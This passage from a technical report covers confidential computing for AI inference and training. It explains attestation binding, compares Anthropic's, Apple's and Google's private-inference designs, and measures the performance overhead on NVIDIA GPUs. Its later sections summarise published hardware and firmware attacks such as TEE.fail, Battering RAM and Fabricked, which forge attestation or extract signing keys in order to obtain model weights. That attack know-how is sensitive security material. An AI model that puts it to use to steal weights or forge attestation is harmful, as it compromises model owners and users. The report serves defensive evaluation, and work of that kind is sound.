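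The CPU and GPU sign separate reports, so two genuine reports don't prove that the chips are working together. An operator could run a real confidential virtual machine, attach an unprotected GPU to it, and forward a report from a protected GPU in another server. Both signatures would be valid, but the weights would end up in the unprotected GPU.

To prevent this, the driver inside the virtual machine checks the GPU's report over the same connection on which it sets up the encryption keys. The key server can rely on this check because it has approved the driver's hash. The virtual machine then ties everything together in the CPU's report, which has a 64-byte field for data of its choice:

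field = hash(nonce, temporary public key, GPU reports)

The key server receives the three items separately, computes the hash itself and compares its result with the original hash. If someone has swapped a GPU report or the public key, the two hashes differ.

The report must include the machine's public key to tie the evidence to the connection. Otherwise, an operator could forward a genuine report from a protected machine but attach their own public key, and the key server would encrypt the weight key for the operator.

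Venice, which resells private inference, had a flaw of this kind on the user's side. According to Miller, the key for encrypting the model's answers travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrote it every time. An insider could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

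A coding mistake can also make a binding check pass when it should fail. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) at the security firm NCC Group reviewed the software library that connects users' devices to Google's private AI service. The library's function for checking the binding reported success if there was no successful attestation to check. The reviewers said this shouldn't arise in normal use, but they advised Google to make the function fail instead.

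### The unverified switches in B300 servers

On a B300 server with several tenants, a tenant can't verify the operator's Fabric Manager program or the switch routes it sets, as Yin and Wang found. The evidence therefore contains nothing about them for the key server to compare with an approved value, so server A in the example would pass whatever its switches were doing.

The finding is credible, partly because Phala sells confidential computing and had little reason to exaggerate the gap. It is less clear how much harm the gap allows. If NVLink encryption is sound, a bad route is more likely to stop a job than to leak weights. The team hit such a fault by accident, when outdated partition data in Fabric Manager caused errors inside a tenant's virtual machine.

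Yin and Wang suggest running Fabric Manager in a separate virtual machine that can attest to its own software, and signing the routing tables so that tenants can check them. Later, the switches could use a protocol like TDISP.

It isn't established that Vera Rubin closes the gap. NVIDIA claims protection across CPUs and GPUs, but a tenant can't tell from those claims who programmed the switches. This matters less to a customer who rents a whole rack, because no other tenant has GPUs on those switches that misrouted data could reach. A customer who rents only part of a rack should ask for signed measurements of the switch firmware, the control software and the routes.

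### Model owner, operator and user

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties with different needs. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the operator and the user. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from the operator and the model owner. The operator wants to show the model owner and the user that it can't read their data.

One program has to decrypt both the weights and the prompts. A model owner who wrote it could make it secretly log the prompts, and an operator who wrote it could make it secretly export the weights. The paper proposes a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so every party can read its source code. The loader receives the weights and prompts only after attestation.

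The parties need to check that the running program was built from the source they read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then build the loader, hash it and compare the result with the hash in the attestation report. If the build isn't reproducible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or rely on a third party to do so.

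The model owner also has to decide where to run the key server. A cloud company's key service is the easiest choice and may already support attestation, but someone who breaks into the owner's cloud administrator account could change the policy and decrypt the weights. Running the key server on the owner's machine avoids this, though the owner then has to protect it and write the attestation checks correctly. The key server can also run inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves. The research organization RAND calls for this isolation of keys for models that need its two highest security levels. This setup is harder to build because some protected environments have no permanent storage and lose the key when they shut down.

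For the riskiest models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

### What published designs let outsiders check

A transparency log helps users who can't inspect a machine themselves. It is an append-only public list, usually of hashes of approved software. If a user's device accepts only software on the list, the provider can't secretly give one person a modified version. The log doesn't show whether the software is safe, so someone still has to examine it.

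Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describe designs that differ widely in what outsiders can check.

| Design | What outsiders can check | Whom they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's loader | Nothing yet; Anthropic is exploring outside validation and independent key servers | Anthropic and its compute providers |
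| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Published program files; test machines for researchers | Apple, which approves all the software, and the chipmakers |
| Google's Private AI Compute, as of November 2025 | Hashes of program files in a public ledger; a summary of an outside review | Google as a whole |

Anthropic presents its design as early research. A small loader in its own virtual machine decrypts the data and passes it to the accelerator. The rest of the serving software doesn't handle unencrypted data, so it can change often. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which requires review by several engineers. But this version relies on compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building, because protected memory sharing between CPUs and accelerators wasn't mature enough. It would therefore protect better against an intruder in Anthropic's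 own systems than against a dishonest compute provider.

Anthropic may also limit how fast data can leave machines that hold unencrypted weights. At one megabyte per second, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 18 days.

Apple's design gives outsiders the most to examine. On June 8, 2026, Apple extended the service from its own data centres to Google's, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple controls the software and Google operates the machines, so neither company does both. Apple says it records all the Google hardware in an append-only ledger, which makes it harder to add a tampered machine undetected. At launch, Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

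Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher found a path traversal flaw, a type of bug that can give access to files outside the intended folder, in Apple's service and received $150,000. Apple also publishes an auditor's report, *SOC 3* (2026), in which Ernst & Young examined the company's statement about its controls over the provisioning system. The report covers a period that ended on April 30, before Apple announced the move to Google's machines.

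In Google's service, Google owns the model, operates the servers and makes the accelerator. The servers check one another's attestation against Google's internal values. According to Anderson and colleagues, an internal system called Borg Prime approves each server, and the user's phone trusts a public key built into its software. A single rogue administrator would find it very hard to get at user data. But Google as an organization could have Borg Prime approve a modified server, and the phone wouldn't detect the change.

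The review took 100 person-days and found no serious leak, but it excluded the AMD-based platform that isolates the virtual machines. The reviewers also had to rely on Google for some evidence. For instance, they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed programs to show that no memory contents were saved.

Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. Publishing hashes is a useful first step because Google can't later deny which file it listed, but reviewers can't find bugs in a file from its hash alone. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced storage that persists across a user's devices. The original design discarded user data at the end of each session, so reviewers now also need to check who can decrypt the stored data.

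OpenAI said in November that it was also testing private inference, according to Miller. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the Canadian AI company Cohere plans to publish its whole serving program so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. The journal app takes the simpler approach of building the approved values into its open-source code, so jer and extro can't change them without releasing a new version that everyone can see.

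Publishing code helps only if someone reads it carefully. The app company teemoon reviewed every NEAR AI software image from July onwards and noted in August that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, but it missed the two flaws that let the attacker exploit this. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice build on.

### Relying on the chipmaker

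All these checks depend on the chipmakers. NVIDIA puts the private key in each GPU and says it destroys all other copies during manufacturing. It also runs the root certificate authority, signs the firmware, supplies the approved measurements and operates the attestation service that compares them with the GPU's own. If NVIDIA's signing systems were compromised, an attacker could certify a fake GPU or approve malicious firmware, and the key server would accept either.

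Nertney describes a local option in which the developer's own software checks the evidence. The developer then doesn't have to rely on NVIDIA's service being online or returning truthful results, but still needs NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. The developer can also save the reference values for versions it has tested and reject all others, even if NVIDIA approves them. This protects against a bad update, but not against a flaw already present in the tested versions.

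Local checking also allows a site to operate without an outside connection, but its revocation list goes out of date between updates. If the site updates the list once a month, it could accept a stolen key for almost a month after NVIDIA revokes it. The policy should set a maximum age for the list and block key release once the list exceeds it. A shorter limit is safer, but a missed update could then keep a restarted model offline.

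Apple reduces its dependence on any one maker by requiring evidence from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data, so an attacker would have to compromise more than one vendor. Google's first confidential TPU, the 8tx, also involves a second company. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the 8tx uses AMD host processors, probably because the confidential software that Google has already had audited runs only on x86, the processor family used in AMD's and Intel's server chips. Customers can use AMD's keys to verify the host, but they still have to trust Google for the TPU.

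## Measuring and reducing the performance cost of confidential computing

A machine can pass every attestation check and still be too slow in protected mode. Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to more than half of a machine's output. Most of this variation comes from differences in software and workload, because the GPU does arithmetic at nearly the same speed in either mode.

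### A fair test

A fair test runs the same model under the same load on the same machine, once with protection and once without. Asad and Grunseid did this on an Intel server with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks and GPUs for both runs. For the protected run, they switched on the GPUs' confidential mode and started the virtual machine under Intel's TDX, so their results show the combined effect on performance of protecting the processor and the GPUs.

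Paired tests can still give misleading results. Earlier programs can leave a protected GPU in a state where it appears fully busy but works slowly. One early run showed a 16% loss on a workload that really loses 2%, so Asad and Grunseid rebooted before each measurement. Results also vary by chance. Single runs of one set-up gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%, while two sessions of five repeats gave 2.8% and 3.6%.

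Reported overhead also depends on the quantity measured and the baseline. A step that takes twice as long has 100% more latency but only 50% less throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated relative to the protected speed. Relative to the unprotected speed, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. To make up for a loss, an operator needs 1/(1 − loss) times as many GPUs, so a 3% loss requires about 3% more and a 39% loss requires 64% more.

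### The cost of each command

In protected mode, the CPU sends commands to the GPU over an encrypted channel. Most of these commands start one small program. Asad and Grunseid timed the commands with a test program that used no serving software. Protection added about 12 microseconds to each command, increasing the time from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds.

They then looked for the same cost in a real server. On one B200, vLLM generated text for eight conversations at once with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. It produced 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. Each step produces one token per conversation, so the step times are

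without protection: 8 ÷ 1,772 = 4.51 ms

with protection: 8 ÷ 1,179 = 6.79 ms

The extra 2.28 ms corresponds to about 185 commands at 12 microseconds each. Asad and Grunseid calculated this count from the measured times and say it matches the number of commands vLLM sends, because vLLM splits the model at every attention layer.

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can replay with a single command. In the test program, a step with 181 separate commands slowed from 2.64 to 6.36 ms with confidential computing enabled. As a single graph, it slowed only from 2.50 to 2.59 ms. The slowdown with separate commands was about 20 microseconds per command, so the 12-microsecond figure is better treated as a minimum.

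In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil, which sells private inference, found a similar delay on B300 GPUs. Launching one program took 7.4 microseconds without confidential computing and 26 with it. Running vLLM without CUDA graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead. Both teams also found that commands take longer when a virtual machine has several GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per command with eight.

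Larger batches reduce the relative slowdown because protection adds a roughly fixed amount of time to each step. When Verma and Drean ran Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with vLLM, protection increased the time between tokens by 118% for a single short request but by 49% for 32 requests with long prompts. Protection therefore causes the largest relative slowdown for services that need the fastest possible answers for a few users.

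### Small copies that delay the next step

After each decode step, the GPU sends the chosen tokens back to the CPU. Serving software normally requests this copy and prepares the next step while the copy completes. In protected mode the request doesn't return until the copy has finished, so the CPU can't prepare the next step and the GPU runs out of work.

Asad and Grunseid measured the performance cost of confidential computing by running Qwen3-8B on one B200 GPU with the standard release of SGLang. Turning it on cut throughput by 34 to 39%. With 64 simultaneous requests, the share of time the GPU was busy fell from 74% to 57%, and its power draw also fell.

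The remedy is to move the copy to a separate worker thread, so the main program can continue while that thread waits. In Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU test, this cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, matching the unprotected speed. With the same patches on a 72-billion-parameter model, the performance loss was under 1% for ordinary requests at every load tested, but reached 6.5% when both prompts and answers were long.

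Yin and Wang found a related problem when they ran a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM on a B300. Throughput fell by 26% with confidential computing on. vLLM made six small copies to the GPU in each step, and each took 1.389 ms instead of 0.032 ms. Together, the copies added about 8.1 ms, nearly all of the 8.7 ms increase in time per token. Yin and Wang therefore attribute the slowdown to the copies and rule out program-launch overhead, which Asad and Grunseid consider the main cause in their vLLM test.

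Each explanation can be right for its own set-up. At Asad and Grunseid's rate, 185 commands would add only 2.2 ms to the B300 step, about a quarter of the increase. The cause of the slow copies is less clear. In a separate test, Yin and Wang's protected machine copied 32 bytes from the GPU in about 40 microseconds, so most of the 1,389 microseconds was probably spent waiting behind other work.

This would also explain why changing the schedule helped but five other code changes hardly did. By default, vLLM prepares one step while still collecting the results of the previous one. Yin and Wang turned this overlap off with a single setting.

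| vLLM scheduling, 128 requests at once | Unprotected, tokens per second | Protected, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping steps (default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| One step after another | 4,153 | 4,104 |

The setting recovers 554 of the 972 tokens per second lost, or 57%. Yin and Wang point out that with this setting, the protected server is only about 1% slower than an unprotected one that also runs its steps one after another. But an operator who turned protection off would turn overlapping back on, so the practical loss is 9%.

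A worker thread also raised throughput on the B300, from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, compared with 6,020 without protection. The patch therefore closed about half the gap. Yin and Wang describe it as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the share of normal speed that the server reached. They didn't have time to repeat the test before returning the machine. On an older H200, a similar patch raised throughput by 6 to 7%, while the scheduling setting made almost no difference, so operators should test both on their own hardware.

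Speculative decoding, the guess-and-check approach behind multi-token prediction, needs more exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead of confidential computing on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. If those figures are increases in time per token, a 1.8-times speedup without confidential computing would shrink to about 1.3 times with it.

### Loading weights and moving caches

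Bulk transfers between CPU and GPU are slow in protected mode because they pass through encrypted staging buffers. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured 55.5 GB/s to the GPU without protection and 11.3 GB/s with it. All transfers within one CUDA context share a few secure channels, so issuing more transfers at once doesn't help. Running several processes, each with its own context, raised the total to 34.2 GB/s.

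In protected mode, ordinary memory is a better choice for transfers than pinned memory, a common optimization that normally lets the GPU read data directly. Verma and Drean found that protection cut transfer speeds from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s for pinned memory, but only from 19.2 to 15.0 GB/s for ordinary memory.

Model loading time on a protected B300 depends heavily on the software. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load the 59 GiB of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. An existing faster loader took 36 seconds, and Yin and Wang's own loader, which sends data through eight contexts at once, took 8.4 seconds, excluding about nine seconds spent opening and closing the contexts. Yin and Wang call the difference between 287 and 8.4 seconds a 34-fold slowdown, but all three measurements were made with protection on, so the ratio compares loaders and doesn't show how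 much protection slows loading.

This matters most during restarts. If the weights of Kimi K3 were divided equally among eight GPUs that all loaded at these speeds, loading would take about 15 minutes with the default loader and 26 seconds with the new one.

KV caches cross the same path when serving software stores them in CPU memory. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, the server restored 1.1 GiB of cache for each request, and confidential computing raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Turning off the overlap between steps reduced it to 413 ms. On another Blackwell GPU, they changed vLLM's policy to store only data that had appeared at least twice, which cut the time to the first token from 1,615 to 544 ms.

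Keeping caches in the GPU's own memory avoids the transfer. When a cache is not already there, loading it is usually faster than recomputing it. The 9.8 GB cache of the typical agent request described earlier would take 0.87 seconds to load at 11.3 GB/s, compared with at least 6.4 seconds to recompute.

Running prefill and decode on separate servers is harder because network cards can't read or write GPU memory directly in protected mode, so the KV cache has to pass through the CPU at both ends. For DeepSeek-V3 with 128,000 tokens of context, each crossing between GPU and CPU would take about 0.8 seconds at the speeds Yin and Wang measured. An unprotected 50 GB/s network card would need 0.18 seconds for the whole transfer. Asad and Grunseid point out this problem but didn't test such a system.

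### The cost of encrypted NVLink

Data that moves between GPUs over NVLink loses much less speed. The table gives Asad and Grunseid's results for four B200s.

| Operation | Unprotected | Protected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |
| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 microseconds | 14.5 microseconds | 3.9 times as long |

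Asad and Grunseid state a 10% loss for both collective operations, but the speeds they report imply losses of 16% and 13%. These higher figures are plausible because their other bandwidth tests showed losses of 11 to 18%. Verma and Drean measured an 11% loss for large transfers on Blackwell.

The fixed delay matters more for small messages. Verma and Drean found that confidential computing adds 10 to 15 microseconds to each exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic, so encryption can't be the main cause. They suspect the delay comes from the GPU's secure firmware, which is closed-source.

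Tensor parallelism loses the most performance because it needs two all-reduces in every layer. In a model with 61 layers, the 122 all-reduces would add 1.2 to 1.8 ms per token. Blackwell also blocks multicast, which prevents the switches from doing the addition, so the GPUs have to send more data.

Using fewer GPUs per copy of the model reduces both overheads. For a single request to Kimi K2.6, Verma and Drean's server kept 59% of its normal speed when they split the model across four GPUs and 46% when they split it across eight. With 128 requests, it kept 73% on four GPUs and 68% on eight.

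Asad and Grunseid saw the same pattern with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. With patched software, confidential computing reduced performance by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs also produced 94% as many tokens as eight, so two copies on four GPUs each would produce nearly twice as many as one copy on all eight. That is a good reason to split the model over four GPUs instead of eight even without confidential computing.

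The loss is also smaller when answers are longer. During prefill, the GPUs have to wait for each all-reduce, which carries data for the whole prompt. During decode, the exchanges are small and largely overlap with memory reads. When MiniMax-M2.7 wrote 256-token answers to 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14.4%. With 2,048-token answers, it was about 3%.

Avoiding tensor parallelism in the attention layers may reduce the performance loss from confidential computing on long prompts. As prompts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% for MiniMax-M2.7 with its attention layers split across two GPUs, but fell from 11.1% to 1.9% for a larger Qwen model that kept attention whole on each GPU. The models and numbers of GPUs also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the split, but the results are consistent with the overhead of exchanging data between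 GPUs.

### Training

The overhead of confidential computing needs to be estimated separately for training. Asad and Grunseid report an overhead of 10 to 13% for training on eight B200s, which they attribute entirely to encrypted exchanges between GPUs.

| Model and number format | Unprotected step | Protected step | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion weights, BF16 | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
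| 41 billion weights, FP8 | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The 10 to 13% range excludes the FP8 run. Asad and Grunseid recommend BF16 for confidential training, but FP8 was slower than BF16 even without confidential computing, so the run was probably poorly tuned. A developer who trains in FP8, as DeepSeek did, should measure the slowdown instead of assuming 13%.

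Verma and Drean found larger losses in fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that has already been trained. Throughput fell 18% on eight H200s and 21% on eight B300s when all the weights were updated. With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, it fell 32% and 30%. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs many of the same commands. The H200s slowed down even though they don't encrypt NVLink, so encrypted exchanges can't explain every training slowdown.

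Sending gradients in fewer, larger pieces reduces the number of fixed delays. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) proposes adjusting their size with an existing setting in data-parallel training software. But larger pieces leave less opportunity to overlap sending with computing, so the best size depends on the model.

None of these figures covers frontier-scale training, which uses many servers. Gradients and tokens would have to pass through each server's CPU on their way to the network, at about 11 GB/s per GPU if one process handles the transfer. With 50 GB/s network cards, DeepSeek-V3's exchanges took as long as its arithmetic, so protecting a run like that on Blackwell servers would probably reduce performance by far more than 13%.

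### Comparing the studies

The next table puts the main serving results on the same basis, as a share of unprotected throughput.

| Study | Hardware and software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, two models | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, patched SGLang | 1.5 to 3% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, vLLM with default scheduling | 13.0 to 27.6% |
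| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, vLLM | 30 to 48% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, patched SGLang | 1.0 to 7.5% |

The NVIDIA row comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which reports a headline figure of 98% of normal performance. Only two of the 14 settings in its table reached 98%, and the average loss was about 4%. NVIDIA also tested without symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up communication between GPUs, so the loss relative to the fastest unprotected set-up may be larger. NVIDIA says it collected time to first token, but its table omits that metric.

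Most of the difference between the rows comes from software. The results of 7.5% or less all come from versions of SGLang with fixes for protected mode. Verma and Drean also found an overhead of about 1% with TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. The loss also depends on load. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, requests arrived at only 1.19 per second and the loss was 1.1%, because the server had idle time.

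The latencies in the H100 study are hard to use. Wang and colleagues sent ten requests per second to the smaller model, but in a separate test the server completed only about 1.5 per second. The average time to first token was 280 seconds without protection and 341 seconds with it, so users would have spent most of that time in a queue. Their test with a fixed number of simultaneous requests is more useful. The larger model's throughput stopped rising at 32 requests with protection and at about 40 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point, which seems reasonable for a single H100 with untuned software.

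Most of these researchers have a commercial interest in the result. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, Yin and Wang work at Phala, and NVIDIA sells the GPUs. Companies that sell confidential computing benefit from reporting small performance losses, so the large losses reported by Phala and Tinfoil are more credible. However, both companies also benefit from showing that they can reduce those losses. Yin and Wang's B300 results and most of Verma and Drean's come from single runs, so differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little.

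### What may change with Vera Rubin

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test that compares a Vera Rubin rack's speed with confidential computing on and off. NVIDIA says performance with it on is "comparable to unencrypted models". vLLM (2026) reports that a Vera Rubin rack has 7.8 times the throughput per GPU of a GB200 rack on recorded agent sessions, but that compares two generations of hardware and doesn't show how much confidential computing slows the rack.

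The Blackwell results come from servers in which Intel processors connect to the GPUs over PCIe. In a Vera Rubin rack, most traffic between processors and GPUs uses the hardware-encrypted CPU–GPU link instead. If the link works as NVIDIA describes, slow model loading and blocked copies should largely disappear.

The overhead of commands may persist. Verma and Drean found that most of the extra launch time on Blackwell came from preparation before encryption, so faster encryption alone wouldn't remove it. Any fixed delay also takes up a larger share of the time on a faster GPU. In the earlier vLLM example, 2.28 ms of delay reduced throughput by a third. If the GPU did its own work twice as fast and the delay stayed the same, the delay would reduce throughput by half. Yin and Wang saw this effect between two Blackwell GPUs, where the same workload lost about 10% of its performance on the slower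 one and 26% on the B300.

Exchanges between GPUs could be the larger problem in a 72-GPU domain. DeepSeek-V3 needs 116 expert exchanges per decode step, so a delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange, as on Blackwell, would add 1.2 to 1.7 ms. The earlier estimate for a whole step on 64 Rubin GPUs with 32 conversations each was 1.7 ms, so protection could nearly double the step time. With 256 conversations per GPU, the same delay would add 12 to 18%. A customer comparing racks should ask for a paired test at the batch size and number of GPUs it plans to use.

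## Judging which attackers confidential computing stops

Confidential computing is worth the loss of speed only if it stops the people who might take the weights. The table shows whether it stops each of seven kinds of attacker, assuming that the developer's key server checks attestation correctly before releasing the key.

| Attacker | Stopped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant on the same server | Yes, if each tenant has whole GPUs | The GPU's firewall and session keys serve one tenant. Tenants who share a GPU can learn something about each other's work. |
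| A cloud administrator using ordinary tools | Yes | Disks, private memory and PCIe traffic show the administrator only ciphertext. |
| An attacker who controls the host's software and firmware | Usually | Makers design the hardware to resist this attacker, but researchers keep finding flaws. |
| Someone with physical access | No | A probe on the server's memory can yield keys for forging attestation. |
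| A supplier | No | Every check relies on the chipmaker, and others could tamper with a server before delivery. |
| The developer's own employee | Only if nobody can approve software or release keys alone | Attestation enforces whatever policy the developer sets, even if a dishonest employee has changed it. |
| A user who copies the model through its outputs | No | The outputs have to leave the protected area. |

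An administrator may also exploit a processor flaw or open the server, in which case the verdict for those attackers applies.

### TEE.fail and forged attestation

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone who puts a probe between a server's processor and its memory modules can defeat attestation. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attack worked on DDR5, the memory type in current Intel and AMD servers.

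The team extracted the key that authenticates an Intel server's attestation reports. The server had all its security updates, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted. With this key, the team could sign a report stating that any computer was running any software under TDX, Intel's protection for virtual machines.

The AMD result was narrower. The team extracted a signing key that OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, was using inside a confidential virtual machine. This shows that such a machine can leak secrets, but the extracted key wasn't the one used to sign AMD's attestation reports.

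The GPU's protection depends on the CPU's, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) points out, so the team didn't need to attack an NVIDIA GPU. If the CPU's report is forged, nothing proves that the GPU is really attached. The team presented genuine GPU evidence from another computer as its own and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI programs with no protection.

A thief could use the same method to steal a model without reading protected memory. The thief would send forged evidence to the developer's key server, receive the key and decrypt the weight files on an ordinary computer. The attack also requires control of the host's operating system, which an operator already has. The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

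### Why encrypted memory can still leak keys

Intel and AMD servers use the physical address when encrypting memory, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. But writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this deterministic encryption as a major root cause of the recent physical attacks.

Suppose a program writes either "yes" or "no" to one address four times, and an observer sees the ciphertexts A, B, A, A. The observer can't decrypt them but knows that the first, third and fourth answers were the same. If the observer also knows that the first answer was "yes", they can work out the rest. Chuang and colleagues did something similar with a small table that Intel's signing software uses. The order the software looked up entries depended on the secret key, so recognizing the entries revealed the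 key.

This works for data with few possible values. Weights are much harder to attack this way because a 16-byte block can hold 32 four-bit weights, which have an enormous number of possible combinations. The main danger to the weights is therefore stolen keys.

The remedy is to mix something new, such as a counter, into the encryption at every write. Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects single programs, did this on desktop processors, but only for a few hundred megabytes. Servers need to protect up to a terabyte. An eight-byte counter for every 64 bytes would take up 125 GB of each terabyte, and the processor would need to fetch counters as well as data. Intel has told the TEE.fail team that an update can't change the encryption circuits in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic as of 2026.

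### WireTap, Battering RAM and the makers' position

Researchers disclosed two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, a few weeks before TEE.fail. WireTap, like TEE.fail, came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, and its hardware cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
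| Method | Observes memory traffic | Redirects memory addresses | Observes memory traffic |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Systems attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | An attestation key | Access to protected memory | An Intel attestation key and an OpenSSL key on AMD |

Battering RAM is hard to detect at start-up. Its developers told The Hacker News (2025) that the device behaves normally while the processor checks its memory and starts redirecting addresses only afterwards.

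Intel and AMD consider all three attacks outside the protection they promise. Intel (2025) says its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It recommends an integrity mode, available on newer processors, as additional protection against redirection, but that mode wouldn't stop a probe that only observes. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected, which covers every generation that supported TDX at the time. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

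Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what confidential computing should protect against. Intel can fairly reply that it disclosed in 2021 that physical attacks weren't covered. But customers often buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the cloud company, whose staff can reach the machines. The lack of protection against physical attacks is therefore a serious problem for anyone protecting frontier weights.

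A developer can still make the attack much harder by accepting only listed processors. When the operator installs a server in a guarded building, the developer records the identity of its processor, and the key server rejects all others. A thief could otherwise buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to impersonate a machine in a data centre. The list means the thief has to tamper with a particular server inside the building. Chuang and colleagues recommend this approach, and Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates. The developer no longer has to trust everyone with a login, but still has to trust the building's guards and technicians.

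### Attacks through the host's software

Attackers without physical access to the machine look for flaws in the processor. In 2026, researchers published several attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP that require only control of the host.

Tom's Hardware describes an attack called Fabricked, which changes how the processor routes memory traffic during start-up. A malicious host can then read and write a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. The attack works every time and doesn't require any code inside the virtual machine.

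*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the host to corrupt a program's stack pointer, which tells the processor where the program keeps its working data. The attack exploits simultaneous multithreading, in which two threads share one processor core. AMD has released mitigations, according to its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, so requiring a minimum firmware version can exclude this flaw.

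Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't always help. AMD processors derive the key that signs attestation reports from a secret seed in the chip and from the firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software attack that extracts this seed from EPYC Milan, a processor generation from 2021. The attack exploits a flaw in firmware decryption to run code on the chip's security processor, then reads the seed through a badly protected controller. With the seed, an attacker can calculate the key for any firmware version and make an outdated machine appear up to date. A cautious developer would refuse Milan processors altogether.

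All three attacks target AMD, but this may reflect where researchers have looked more than a difference in quality.

Even without a flaw, the host can use side channels to learn things such as which parts of memory a program uses and when. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a tool that lets a host trace the memory accesses of Intel confidential virtual machines down to a single cache line, usually 64 bytes. AMD's *SNPeek* describes a similar toolkit for AMD's processors. AMD considers these side channels known and out of scope, and advises programmers to use algorithms whose timing doesn't depend on secret data.

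Side channels probably threaten prompts more than weights. Looking up each word of a prompt in a table accesses different memory addresses for different words, while multiplying by a weight matrix accesses the same addresses whatever numbers the matrix contains.

### Side channels and memory errors on GPUs

GPUs have side channels too, especially when customers share a GPU. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a Grace CPU with a Hopper GPU. An operator can divide the GPU into partitions and rent them to different customers. Hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region of CPU memory, and the driver moves frequently used pages into the GPU's own memory. All the partitions share the counters and the driver, so one customer's work can delay page moves for another.

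By timing these delays, the team identified a neighbour's language model with about 90% accuracy and estimated prompt lengths with an average error of 4.6 tokens. Two cooperating programs in different partitions could exchange about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, 500 GB of weights would take about 15 years to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only 0.03 seconds.

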